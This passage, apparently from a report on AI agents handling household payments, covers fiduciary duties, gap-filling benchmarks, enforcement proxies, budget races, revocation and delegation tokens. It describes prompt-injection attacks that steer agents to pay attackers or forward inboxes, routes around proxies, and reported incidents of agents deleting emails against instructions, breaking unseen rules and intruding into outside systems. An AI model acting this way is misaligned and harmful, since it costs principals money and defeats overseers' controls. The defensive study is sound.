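The agent could try to copy her attitude to risk, or its designers could give it a standard one. Copying respects her preferences, but they are hard to measure. Benthall and Shekman note that people judge the same choice differently depending on whether it is presented as a chance of gain or a risk of loss. She might accept the variable tariff if the agent described it as an even chance of saving €200, but refuse it if the description was an even chance of paying €100 extra. Her decisions with real money, such as taking a fixed-rate mortgage, are probably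 better evidence. But most people make few such decisions, and someone cautious about a mortgage may not be cautious about an electricity bill.

A standard attitude is easier to check, but it ignores individual differences. Under the prudent investor rule, for example, a trustee does not necessarily have to sell shares in a company because a beneficiary objects to its politics. A household agent could offer a few levels of caution and let the householder choose one. She could also rule out any tariff that might cost over €50 more than the fixed one. A program could apply that limit wherever the supplier guarantees a maximum price, even if the agent has misjudged her attitude to risk.

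### A couple with one account

The fourth step applies when a system has several principals and the designer must decide how to combine their interests. Suppose Ana and Ben share an account with €600 left at the end of the month. Ana would rather pay off their credit card than add to their savings, and Ben would rather add to their savings. Both rank a holiday deposit last.

The agent could give two points to each first choice and one to each second choice. The card and the savings would then tie at three points. If Ben pretends to prefer the holiday to the card, the card drops to two points and savings win. If Ana also pretends to prefer the holiday to savings, all three options tie at two points, and a random tie-break could choose the holiday, which neither of them wanted.

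A better scoring rule would not remove the problem. Benthall and Shekman cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which every rule that picks one winner from ranked preferences either lets one person decide, limits the result to two options, or sometimes rewards people for lying about their preferences. They also discuss an alternative, approval voting, in which each person marks every option they would accept. It is harder to manipulate, and it works if Ana and Ben would both accept savings, but the agent still has no answer if no option is acceptable to both.

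Trust law offers some guidance. A trustee must be impartial between beneficiaries, which rules out favouritism and self-interest but does not require equal treatment. The trustee can also consider the purpose of the arrangement. If Ana and Ben opened the account to pay off debts, that purpose favours paying the credit card. If the purpose is unclear, they could require that both confirm any optional payment. But if they disagreed, the money would stay in the account, which would suit Ben better than Ana.

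### When her instruction works against her

In the fifth step, loyalty, the designer must decide what the agent should do when an instruction conflicts with the principal's interests. On Monday the householder tells the agent to pay her €142 electricity bill immediately. The bill is due on Friday, and her salary arrives on Thursday. The mandate allows the payment, but making it on Monday would overdraw her account and cost her a €35 fee.

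Benthall and Shekman distinguish two legal models of loyalty. Under the obedience model, a fiduciary follows the principal's directions, while under the best-interests model it has more discretion to do what is good for her. They favour the second model for AI because users often cannot understand a complex system well enough to give complete instructions, and its design may manipulate their choices. They give the example of an email provider that briefly keeps deleted messages in case the user deleted them by mistake.

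That example is easy to accept because the provider still follows the instruction and only makes it reversible. If the agent held the electricity payment until Thursday, it would overrule the householder. She may have a good reason to pay today, such as a threat to cut off her supply. A provider with its own commercial interests could also use "best interests" as an excuse to ignore her. A better rule for an agent with a mandate is to tell her about the fee and then follow her decision. The best-interests model is more useful when she has given no instruction, and even then the agent must stay within the mandate.

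Benthall and Shekman combine the general duty of loyalty with specific rules, such as collecting only the data a task needs and avoiding manipulative interfaces. These rules are easier to audit, but they cover only problems that someone anticipated. The general duty requires a designer to represent the principal's interests in a form the system can use. Benthall and Shekman cite a mathematical result showing that if this representation leaves something out, the agent's behaviour can become arbitrarily bad for the principal.

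### Care when the data is thin

The last step is care, which requires designers to inform themselves and prevent foreseeable harm. Benthall and Shekman pay particular attention to what a system assumes about a person when it has little relevant data.

Suppose 2% of households depend on medical equipment at home, and the householder's pattern of electricity use is 1.5 times as likely in those households as in others. Her probability of depending on such equipment then rises from 2% to about 3%. An agent that acts on the most likely case would treat her as an ordinary customer, and might recommend a cheap tariff that lets the supplier interrupt her power when demand is high. A careful designer would make the agent ask about medical equipment before comparing tariffs.

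The designer must decide how much prudence the setting requires, but no settled professional standard exists for such agents yet. Benthall and Shekman therefore warn that following their procedure would not guarantee legal compliance.

### Where loyalty ends

The agent finds a cheaper home insurer, whose application form requires details of past claims. Leaving out last year's burst pipe would save the householder €80. On the law-following view, the agent must answer truthfully even if she tells it to lie, because its loyalty to her does not extend to breaking the law. Human legal agents already have a similar limit, since their duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions.

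In a related argument, Benthall and Shekman say that company directors also serve shareholders by obeying the law, because breaking it can bring fines, lost revenue and a damaged reputation. But this argument is weak when an offence is profitable and unlikely to be discovered. If lying on the form gave the householder a 1% chance of losing a €5,000 insurance payout, the expected loss would be €50, so an agent that only compared costs would lie to save €80. A law-following agent has to exclude illegal options before it compares the rest.

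The agent also has to know what the law requires, which is often much harder than answering a question on a form. Laws differ between countries, and many depend on words such as "reasonable" or on facts the agent cannot see. Benthall and Shekman note that programmers can translate some legal rules into formal logic, while others may require a model trained on examples from experts. They acknowledge that some legal scholars doubt whether engineers can build in compliance at all.

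An agent that refuses whenever it is unsure if an action is legal would fail its principal in many lawful cases, while one that acts despite doubt would sometimes break the law. The provider would also be choosing one interpretation for all its customers on questions where lawyers disagree. An agent that followed every law would follow unjust ones too. Many lawful actions are also harmful, so the legal limit cannot replace the duties of loyalty and care.

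### How well agents fill gaps

Some gaps do no harm. To find out which ones matter, the method in *LHAW* (2026) removes details from a task and tests how agents perform without them. A gap is benign if the agents work out the missing detail and critical if they consistently fail without it.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. For example, an agent told to delete old documents to free up space should keep active projects and files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of the tasks and an average of 72.7% of the criteria per task. On tasks involving irreversible harm, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result, 50%. In 156 partly successful runs that the researchers examined, agents often acted without looking up relevant facts, such as a conflict in the user's calendar.

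These pass rates probably understate how well the models would do on everyday tasks. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, and the agents could not ask questions. Newer models may also do better.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of gaps in the same 48 computer tasks. It tested five models with four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and manage its use of tools, in 20,160 runs. It scored every run against the full task, including rules the agent had not seen.

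| Version of the task | Finished the work | Followed the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, the agents usually left the work unfinished, which a principal would probably notice. When the rules were missing, they finished as often as before but broke the rules in almost every run, and a principal who looked only at the finished work would not see the violations.

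The 4.7% figure needs some caution because the researchers did more than remove the rules. In one task, the agent had to find meeting times, and the full instructions prohibited it from opening a private profile. For the version without rules, the researchers also removed a warning from the profile's description and told the agent to use any such material that seemed useful. A careful human assistant might have opened the profile too. The result shows that agents break rules they have no way of knowing about, but it is weaker evidence about limits that most people would infer.

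Doing well with full instructions did not predict doing well when the instructions had gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two most successful models when they had all the information, but on average they ranked fourth and fifth out of five when some of it was unclear or missing.

An agent can fill some gaps by asking its principal, but models differ widely in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 office tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

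Huang and colleagues estimated how much full answers to their agents' questions would have helped. When the goal was missing, full answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the rules were missing, the rate would have risen only from zero to 3.2%, because agents rarely asked about rules they had no reason to suspect existed. A principal who cares about a limit should therefore write it into the mandate.

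## Enforcing limits while the agent runs

A limit in the mandate protects the householder only if something applies it to every payment. She could copy it into the agent's prompt: "Never spend more than €1,500 a month." Or she could rely on a separate program, which the agent cannot alter, to check each payment before it reaches her bank.

### A limit in the prompt

Agents usually obey the limits in their instructions, as the tests by Huang and colleagues showed. But those limits are only text, and an agent that runs for months builds up more text than its model can read at once. The software around the model then discards or summarises older material, and the spending limit may be lost with it. The model can also read the limit and break it anyway. Either fault could explain why an agent deleted a security researcher's emails after she had told it to wait.

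Repeating the user's request to an agent does little to stop an attacker. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simulated errands and planted malicious instructions in the material they read. With GPT-4o and no defence, the attacker succeeded in 37.8% of cases. Repeating the user's request after every tool call lowered this only to 31.2%.

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, point out that a prompt can include an instruction to respect a budget but cannot block a payment that exceeds it. Developers sometimes write the limit into the application code that runs the agent, which is a stronger control. According to *Mandato*, though, a bug or a misled agent can still bypass a limit in the same code as the agent, and no outsider can verify that the limit was applied.

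### The path of one tool call

*Mandato* puts the limit in a proxy, a program that relays messages between the agent and the bank's tool server. The proxy communicates with both through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent connects to the proxy as if it were the bank's server, so neither the agent nor the bank's software needs rewriting.

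Suppose the agent proposes to pay the water company €38. The call arrives at the enforcement point, a small component that holds it and asks for a decision. A separate decision point looks up the signed mandate, the list of revoked mandates and the month's running total, and applies the rule of permit, escalate or deny. The enforcement point then does one of three things:

- It forwards a permitted call to the real tool server and passes the result back to the agent.
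- It parks a call that needs confirmation. The householder sees the call on a console, and MCP's support for long-running tasks means that the connection need not stay open for two days while she decides.
- It blocks a denied call, so nothing reaches the bank.

In every case the system logs the decision, including the result of each test.

Separating the decision point from the enforcement point keeps the enforcement point simple enough to inspect closely and lets several enforcement points use the same mandates and counters. If the decision point stops responding, the enforcement point blocks everything. This protects the householder's money, but a long outage could make her late paying her water bill.

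When it refuses a call, the system described in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can end the run, ask the user or return an error explaining which condition failed. By default it returns the error and tells the agent to continue the original task by other means. Checks of this kind can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small programs that inspected a call's arguments and the database's state raised task success on one benchmark, because they stopped mistaken changes that the agent could not have recovered from.

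### Closing the other routes

A proxy can enforce limits only if the agent cannot bypass it. In *Mandato*, the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, which identifies itself with a cryptographic certificate that the agent does not hold. Even if the agent learned the bank server's address, it could not open a session with it.

That protects only one route. If the agent also controls a web browser logged in to the householder's bank, it can pay from there and the proxy will never receive the call. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own proxy, which cannot cover tools built into the agent, so a developer has to add the check for those inside the agent's software. Peng and Wu's guarantee likewise excludes administrative scripts and direct changes to the database. Builders therefore need to make a complete list of the ways an agent can affect the outside world,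 and test it. In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents undergoing security evaluations had broken into outside organisations' computer systems.

Commercial products now use the same arrangement. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls check, describes two from Microsoft. The Agent Governance Toolkit makes a rule-based decision on every tool call that passes through its gateway, and Agent 365 routes registered tool servers through a gateway. A householder would probably get her proxy from the company that provides the agent. The proxy would protect her if the agent went wrong, but much less if the company wanted to loosen the rules.

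*Mandato* aims for checking to add no more than 5% to a tool's typical running time in 95% of automatically permitted calls. No measurements have been published yet.

### Two payments at the same moment

A running total can go out of date between the check and the payment. By 20 December, the agent has spent €1,200 of its €1,500 monthly cap. Two of its processes then request payment in parallel, one for a €250 electricity bill and the other for a €250 insurance bill. The decision point checks both requests before either payment is recorded, so each time it calculates a new total of €1,450, which is within the cap. Both payments go through and the total reaches €1,700.

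The arithmetic in both checks was correct, but the second check read the total before the first payment had changed it. Peng and Wu call this "stale authorization", because the system acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed.

The remedy is to reserve the money before permitting the payment. The decision point tests whether

spent + reserved + proposed amount ≤ cap

and, if so, sets the amount aside in the same indivisible step, so that no other request can slip in between.

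| Event | Check, then pay | Reserve, then pay |
|---|---|---|
| Start | €1,200 spent | €1,200 spent, nothing reserved |
| Electricity asks for €250 | €1,200 + €250 = €1,450, permitted | €1,200 + €0 + €250 = €1,450, permitted and €250 reserved |
| Insurance asks for €250 | €1,200 + €250 = €1,450, permitted | €1,200 + €250 + €250 = €1,700, denied |
| Final total | €1,700 | €1,450 |

Peng and Wu measured the difference with 256 simultaneous transfers against a budget that had room for 50. When the program checked the budget first and updated the total later, it let through about 80. When it used reservations, it let through exactly 50. One of the versions that failed used the rule language Cedar. Cedar applied its rules correctly to the totals it received, but the surrounding program had let those totals go out of date.

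The same race occurs in practice. *Token Budgets* catalogues 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets and attributes 11 catalogued incidents to parallel sub-agents drawing on one budget. In the paper's reproduction of this pattern, the sub-agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs with an uncoordinated counter and in none with a properly locked one.

*Global Coherence* (2026) shows that agents which each check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. It offers two solutions, a central ledger or separate quotas that add up to the total. Either would prevent the overspend, but a central ledger suits the householder better. With equal quotas, each process on 20 December would have had €150 of the remaining €300, so neither could have paid a €250 bill, although she had enough left for one.

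If the bank does not answer, the system has to decide what to do with the reserved €250. The payment may have failed, or it may have succeeded and the confirmation may be late. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that the controller cannot tell these two cases apart, so no waiting period makes it safe to release the money. The system has to keep the reservation until the bank confirms that no payment took place. Giving each payment a unique number helps, because the bank can then recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.

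The system must also determine how much money to reserve. The amount of an electricity bill is known before payment, but the price of a call to a language model depends on how much text the model returns. The default method in *Token Budgets* reserved four to six times the actual cost, which tied up money that other tasks could have used.

Waiting for a human gives other payments more time to use up the cap after a request has been checked. Suppose the householder amends her mandate so that payments between €300 and €600 need her confirmation and count towards the same monthly cap. With €1,100 spent, the agent asks to pay the insurer €340. While she thinks about it, a €142 electricity payment goes through. If the system treats her later approval as final, the total reaches €1,582, which is over the cap. If it checks again, it must reject a payment she has just approved. If it reserves the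 €340 when it asks her, it denies the electricity payment at once and her approval stays valid. In Peng and Wu's tests, where competing requests arrived during the wait, checking again invalidated every pending approval, while reserving invalidated none. Neither choice suits every household, since some people would rather pay the electricity company first.

A budget tool protects only the totals it controls. In a scripted purchasing test without a language model, Peng and Wu found that Microsoft's toolkit kept each agent's daily spending within its limit. But other rules governed the team's budget and the stock of goods, and in every run one team and one item exceeded their limits.

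### Measuring whether agents can be hijacked

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the usual test of such defences. It has 97 tasks for an agent to perform in simulated email, chat, travel and banking applications, such as paying a bill saved in a file. Each of its 629 security cases pairs a task with an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, and the attacker's instruction is planted where the agent will read it.

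Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got the money. The test doesn't use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might fool the judge too. It produces two main figures, the share of tasks the agent completes and the share of attacks that succeed. Both are needed because a defence that blocked every call would stop every attack but also keep the agent from doing its work.

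### Progent: permission rules that change with the task

Progent applies rules to tool names and arguments and denies any call that no rule allows. Prohibitions take precedence over permissions, which avoids the ambiguity in *Mandato*'s "forbid" class. The main difference from a signed mandate is that a language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent works.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list calls for summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model that writes the rules proposes allowing the agent to read emails and post to Slack. These changes need approval because they widen the agent's permissions. Once the agent learns the user's Slack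 name, the model restricts posting to that name, and this restriction takes effect automatically. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this misleads the model into proposing permission to send email, that permission would also need approval, and the approver can refuse it.

A solver, a program that can prove statements about rules, compares the revised rules with the current ones. A revision P′ takes effect without approval only if it allows no calls that the current rules P don't, or A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. The householder's signed mandate has a simpler version of this property, because only her signature can widen it.

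With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. The initial rules alone brought the AgentDojo figure down to 2.5%. To simulate a careless user, the researchers had the system approve every widening of the rules automatically in these tests. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of revisions needed a decision.

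### CaMeL: keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, a 2025 design that shares some authors with AgentDojo, tries to stop untrusted text from influencing the agent's plan at all. Suppose the householder writes, "Pay the invoice in the water company's latest email." One model receives only that sentence and turns it into a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. A second model reads the email and extracts the two values, but cannot call tools. If the email also contains an instruction to forward her messages to a stranger, the program has no step that would carry it out.

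The software that runs the program also tracks where each value came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the software can then accept or refuse a tool call based on the origin of its data. For example, it could catch a forged invoice by refusing to send money to an account number that appeared only in an email.

The weakness is that the planning model has to know the steps in advance, so it could not write a complete program for "do whatever the council's letter asks". *ConfGuard* (2026) cites a figure of 77% of AgentDojo tasks solved, but this weakness rarely matters on that benchmark. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way.

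### A harder test

All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* require the agent to replan. Each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in, so a defence that ignores every instruction it finds cannot succeed. The table shows the results with GPT-4o. DRIFT, the third defence listed, plans the permitted calls at the start, then uses a model to judge departures from the plan.

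| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

The defences blocked nearly all the attacks but also most of the useful work. Progent's rule-writing model had trouble choosing the right permissions from an average of 33 tools, and its errors built up until they blocked almost everything useful.

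There are reasons to read the table with caution. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where agents completed 25.0% of tasks, though this was still well below the 51.7% they completed without a defence. The first author of *AgentDyn* also created DRIFT, which did best of the three. The researchers also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user to confirm anything. A digital fiduciary could ask its principal, which would let it complete some of the tasks that failed but would mean more interruptions.

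*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) instead learns limits from past behaviour. It records which tools an agent used in earlier legitimate runs and where the arguments came from, and flags calls that do not fit the pattern. A language model judges the few cases that remain unclear. On tasks from AgentDojo and *AgentDyn* combined, Agent-Sentry allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs and blocked 94.3% of attacks. In the same comparison, Progent allowed 93.7% and blocked 88.4%, while CaMeL allowed 31.0% and blocked 99.3%.

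Progent's 93.7% is not directly comparable with the 6.7% in the table because the two studies measured different things. Sequeira and colleagues counted legitimate runs that a defence let through, whereas Li and colleagues counted tasks that an agent finished with the defence in place. Sequeira and colleagues were also testing their own system against its rivals. Another weakness for present purposes is that their method relies partly on the agent's own reports of where each value came from. They check those reports against the source text, but acknowledge that this only reduces the reliance.

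They also found that CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per run, Progent 4.3 and the comparable version of Agent-Sentry 5.5. A household paying its bills would not notice the difference, though someone waiting for an answer would. The number of legitimate tasks that a defence blocks matters far more to the household.

Her mandate is also an easier case than these benchmarks. It covers two tools and four payees, and she approved the rules before the agent read any outside text. No model has to predict during a task which of 33 tools the agent needs. The drawback is that the agent must ask her or give up whenever something unexpected happens.

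### Revocation and stopping

On 10 December, with €552 spent that month, the householder decides to withdraw the mandate. In *Mandato* she signs a revocation that names the mandate, and the system sends it to every enforcement point. Until the revocation arrives, an enforcement point keeps permitting payments that fit the grants, so an agent that has gone wrong could spend the remaining €948 of the quota.

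Software could spend that €948 in seconds, with three payments of €300 and one of €48. Shortening the revocation delay from a minute to 30 seconds might save her nothing, but a smaller quota would certainly save her money. A very long delay would cost her more, because the quota renews each month. If an enforcement point never received the revocation, it could permit another €1,500 in January and again in February, for a total of €3,948 before the mandate expired.

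*Mandato* prevents this by making each enforcement point block every call if its list of revocations is older than a set limit. With a five-minute limit, a revoked mandate could stay in use for about five minutes at most if the revocation message is lost. A shorter limit reduces that period but makes a brief network fault more likely to block legitimate payments. For a household that pays a few bills a month, the simplest approach is to check a central list before every payment. A company whose agents make thousands of calls a minute may prefer to accept a short delay before revocations take effect.

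The remaining quota is a reliable ceiling only if all the enforcement points share one counter. If two of them lost contact and relied on separate copies, each could permit €948. *Mandato* lists revocation lag among the situations its system must handle, but its evaluation plan does not include measuring it. Anyone choosing such a system should ask how long the lag is and what happens when the network fails.

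A revocation cannot recall a payment that the bank has already accepted, but it should cancel calls that are waiting for approval. If the agent requested a change of supplier on 9 December and the householder absent-mindedly confirmed it on the 11th, after the mandate was revoked, the decision point would need to check the mandate again and refuse.

Stopping the agent is a separate step from revoking its mandate. After a revocation, the program may keep reading her emails and proposing payments, which the enforcement point blocks. If she shuts the program down but leaves the mandate in force, a timer or an automatic restart could bring it back with all its authority. She should therefore revoke the mandate first and then shut the program down. She should also find out what the agent was in the middle of doing, because if it had cancelled her old home insurance but not yet bought the new policy,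 she would be uninsured.

### Permitted and still wrong

Enforcement restricts the agent to actions it has authority to take, but it cannot ensure that those actions are sensible. For example, the enforcement point will permit payment of the €270 electricity bill even though the bill is based on a misread meter.

Shi and colleagues ran into this limit in their tests. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards a particular hotel, because the hotel is a legitimate choice and the booking needs no extra permission. Sequeira and colleagues give the example of an email address that belongs to a genuine recipient in some tasks and is the attacker's target in others. Putting the address on an approved list lets the attack through, but leaving it off blocks the genuine emails.

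More elaborate rules can catch some of these cases. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most defences in use judge one call at a time, and examines rules that cover several steps. For example, a company might allow its agent to read the customer list and to send emails, but forbid it to email an outsider after reading the list. *ConfGuard*, designed for agents that plan machine maintenance, compares the values in a call with a physical model of the machine and rejects those that are inconsistent with it. A similar check could compare the €270 bill with the householder's earlier ones and refer it to her. Such rules let a program test some things that would otherwise require judgement, but someone has to think of each rule first, and there is no physical model for judging whether an insurance policy is good.

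Other harm involves no forbidden tool call. If the agent tells the householder that a poor tariff is the cheapest available, the enforcement point has nothing to block. She may then confirm the switch, and the system will carry it out with her approval on record.

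## Proving the agent's authority to others

The enforcement point that protects the householder's money runs on her side of the transaction, and her bank does not know about it. If she gives the bills agent her banking password, every payment looks to the bank as though she made it herself. The bank cannot tell that she limited the agent to four payees, so it cannot refuse a transfer to a fifth. A thief who copied the password from the agent's memory could do anything with the account that she can.

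A shared login can also mislead someone who deals with the agent in good faith. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credentials had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

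### What the other side needs to know

A bank, shop or clinic needs to know who the principal is, who operates the agent and what the principal has allowed it to do. Unless it knows the operator, it has nobody to call when a thousand copies of the same agent malfunction. It also can't limit the agent to what the principal has allowed if it doesn't know what that is, so it can only give the agent full access or none. South and colleagues add that it should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent.

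Websites often sort visitors by the user-agent string, a label that a browser or other program sends with each request. But a program can send any label its maker chooses, so the string doesn't prove who operates the program or on whose behalf.

### Tokens and signatures

A digital signature offers better proof. The householder's phone holds a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone may have the matching public key. The phone uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular document. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that document, and the check fails if a single character has changed. Here, a token is a short signed statement that one program can present to another.

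South and colleagues build their design on two standards that many websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a calendar service read a traveller's itinerary from an airline without learning her airline password. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the traveller is, through a company called an OpenID provider. For the householder, the extended version would work like this:

1. She logs in to her OpenID provider, which issues an ID token stating who she is.
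2. She registers the bills agent with the provider. The agent receives an agent-ID token with a unique identifier, which can also describe its abilities and known limitations. Registration could happen in the background when she sets up the agent.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent. It also states what the agent may do, when the authority expires and where to check whether she has revoked it.
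4. The agent presents the tokens to her electricity company. The company checks her signature, confirms both identities with the provider and compares the request with the permission before it opens her account.

If the token allows the agent only to read the householder's bills, the company can refuse a request to change her tariff. The company and the householder can each enforce this limit without relying on the other's enforcement point.

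The company's software must still be able to apply the permission, so South and colleagues recommend describing the agent's authority mainly by the accounts, files and tools it may use, rather than by its tasks.

The design also reduces privacy, because an OpenID provider that confirms every request can build a record of where the householder does business. The alternative is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that the recipient may be able to check without asking a central company. The agent can choose to reveal only the relevant parts of it. OpenID software has better-tested support for renewing and revoking tokens, so South and colleagues expect many systems to combine the two.

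A valid token does not show that the agent is behaving well, because an agent that has followed a prompt injection still holds the same tokens and keys as before.

### A purchase with the buyer present

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies similar ideas to shopping. Its designers assume that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model involved as a possible attacker. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore requires every check to run in ordinary code. The screen where the buyer gives her approval, called the trusted surface, must not depend on a language model either.

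The protocol divides the buyer's authority into two mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider (the company that holds her card details) and the other payment companies involved. Each mandate can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, specifying one purchase.

| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it, and when |
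|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and shops; the agent's public key | The buyer, before she leaves the agent to shop |
| Open Payment | Limits such as a price range, permitted payees and permitted cards; the agent's public key; a link to the open Checkout Mandate | The buyer, at the same time |
| Closed Checkout | The final basket, as signed by the shop | The buyer if she is present, otherwise the agent, once the basket is final |
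| Closed Payment | The amount, payee and card; a link to the same basket | The same signer, at the same time |

The documentation uses a pair of limited-edition trainers costing $199 as its example. If the buyer is present, she needs only the closed mandates:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the item and price.
2. The agent drafts both closed mandates. The trusted surface shows them to the buyer, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example, and the surface signs them.
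3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider. The provider checks it and releases a payment token for this purchase.
4. The agent sends that token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop confirms that the buyer approved the basket it signed, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to the same basket.
5. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

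Both mandates contain a hash of the basket, a short code computed from its contents. If an attacker swapped the trainers for something else after the buyer approved them, the hash would change and the shop would refuse the order.

### A purchase while she is away

If the trainers go on sale when the buyer will be busy, she can approve the open mandates in advance. In the documentation's example, they allow one pair of this model in a women's size 9, from one named shop, for at most $200, and they expire after an hour. When the shop has the trainers in stock, the agent signs the closed mandates itself and presents them alongside the open ones. The shop checks the basket against the open Checkout Mandate, and the credential provider checks the price against the open Payment Mandate.

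The agent's signature carries authority only because the buyer approved the limits and named the agent's public key in them. The signature alone is not evidence of what she wanted. Because the key is named, a thief who copied the mandates could not use them without the agent's private key. If the shop cannot tell whether a basket meets the buyer's conditions, it can refuse the purchase and require her to return and approve it directly.

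An open Payment Mandate can also cover repeated payments, such as one a month for a year within a total budget. AP2 adds the proposed payment to the total before comparing it with the budget, which avoids approving one payment too many. Someone still has to keep the running total. If the mandate allowed cards from two banks, each bank would need to know what the other had already paid.

Implementers also have to agree on units. The documentation defines the limits of a price range in cents, but its short example gives a maximum of 100.50. If a program read "100" as cents when the buyer meant dollars, it would refuse nearly every purchase. The opposite mistake would multiply her limit by a hundred.

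Three other points depend more on trust than the signatures suggest:

- The buyer does not always sign with her own key. In one version of the scheme, the agent's provider shows her the mandate and then signs with the provider's key. This is simpler, but the shop has to trust the provider's word that she agreed, and so does she if they later disagree about it.
- The rules tell the agent not to use one open mandate for a second purchase unless the first shop has refused it. The payment companies may reject a duplicate but do not have to. An agent under an attacker's control might therefore buy two pairs, unless ordinary code guards its signing key.
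- AP2 leaves the identification of agents to the commerce protocol around it. A shop could know that the buyer had authorised the purchase without knowing which company operates the agent.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the buyer approved and what the shop promised. They do not determine who bears the loss, and in some cases the law lets a shop rely on authority the agent only appeared to have.

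### Passing authority to another agent

The bills agent might want help from a specialist agent that compares electricity tariffs. The householder's mandate does not allow delegation, so she would first have to sign a new version that permitted it. *Mandato* then accepts a sub-mandate only if it passes on no more authority than the original, a rule called attenuation. With a prime marking the sub-mandate's fields, the conditions are:

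- Scope is no wider: Σ′ ⊆ Σ.
- Conditions are no looser: Γ′ ⊇ Γ. The sub-mandate must keep every original condition and may add more.
- Validity is no longer: V′ ⊆ V.
- The oversight class is no weaker, so "confirm" cannot become "auto".

The table applies them to two possible sub-mandates for the specialist.

| | Householder's mandate | Valid sub-mandate | Invalid sub-mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
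| Scope | Change electricity, internet or insurance supplier | Change electricity supplier | Change electricity supplier |
| Conditions | Sessions from her account; purpose "household bills" | The same, and only on weekdays | The same, and only on weekdays |
| Validity | 1 December to 28 February | 1 to 31 January | 1 to 31 January |
| Oversight class | confirm | confirm | auto |

The invalid sub-mandate is narrower than the householder's mandate in three respects but broader in a fourth, because it would let the specialist switch her supplier without asking her. The bills agent itself cannot do that, so the enforcement point would deny every call under the sub-mandate. Under the valid sub-mandate, the specialist's request to switch has to reach the householder, because the bills agent cannot approve it on her behalf.

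To check a call from the specialist, the enforcement point verifies the householder's signature on the first mandate, the bills agent's signature on the second, and every condition in both. If it checked only the second mandate, the bills agent could grant powers it never had. Checking the whole chain also ensures that the specialist loses its authority when the householder's mandate ends.

Quotas are harder to pass on safely. Suppose the bills agent gives three other agents permission to pay bills, each with a quota of €1,500 a month. No single quota exceeds the one the householder set, yet together the agents could spend €4,500. They need either smaller quotas that add up to €1,500 or one shared counter. *Mandato* lists how quotas behave under delegation as an open design question. AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, says that one shopping agent could in principle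 delegate to another but does not describe the method.

### Where the standards stand

Google released version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in April 2026, when it gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for logging in (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). This version introduced the current arrangements for buyers who are away. Many articles still describe the earlier scheme, which had three main types of mandate, including an "Intent Mandate".

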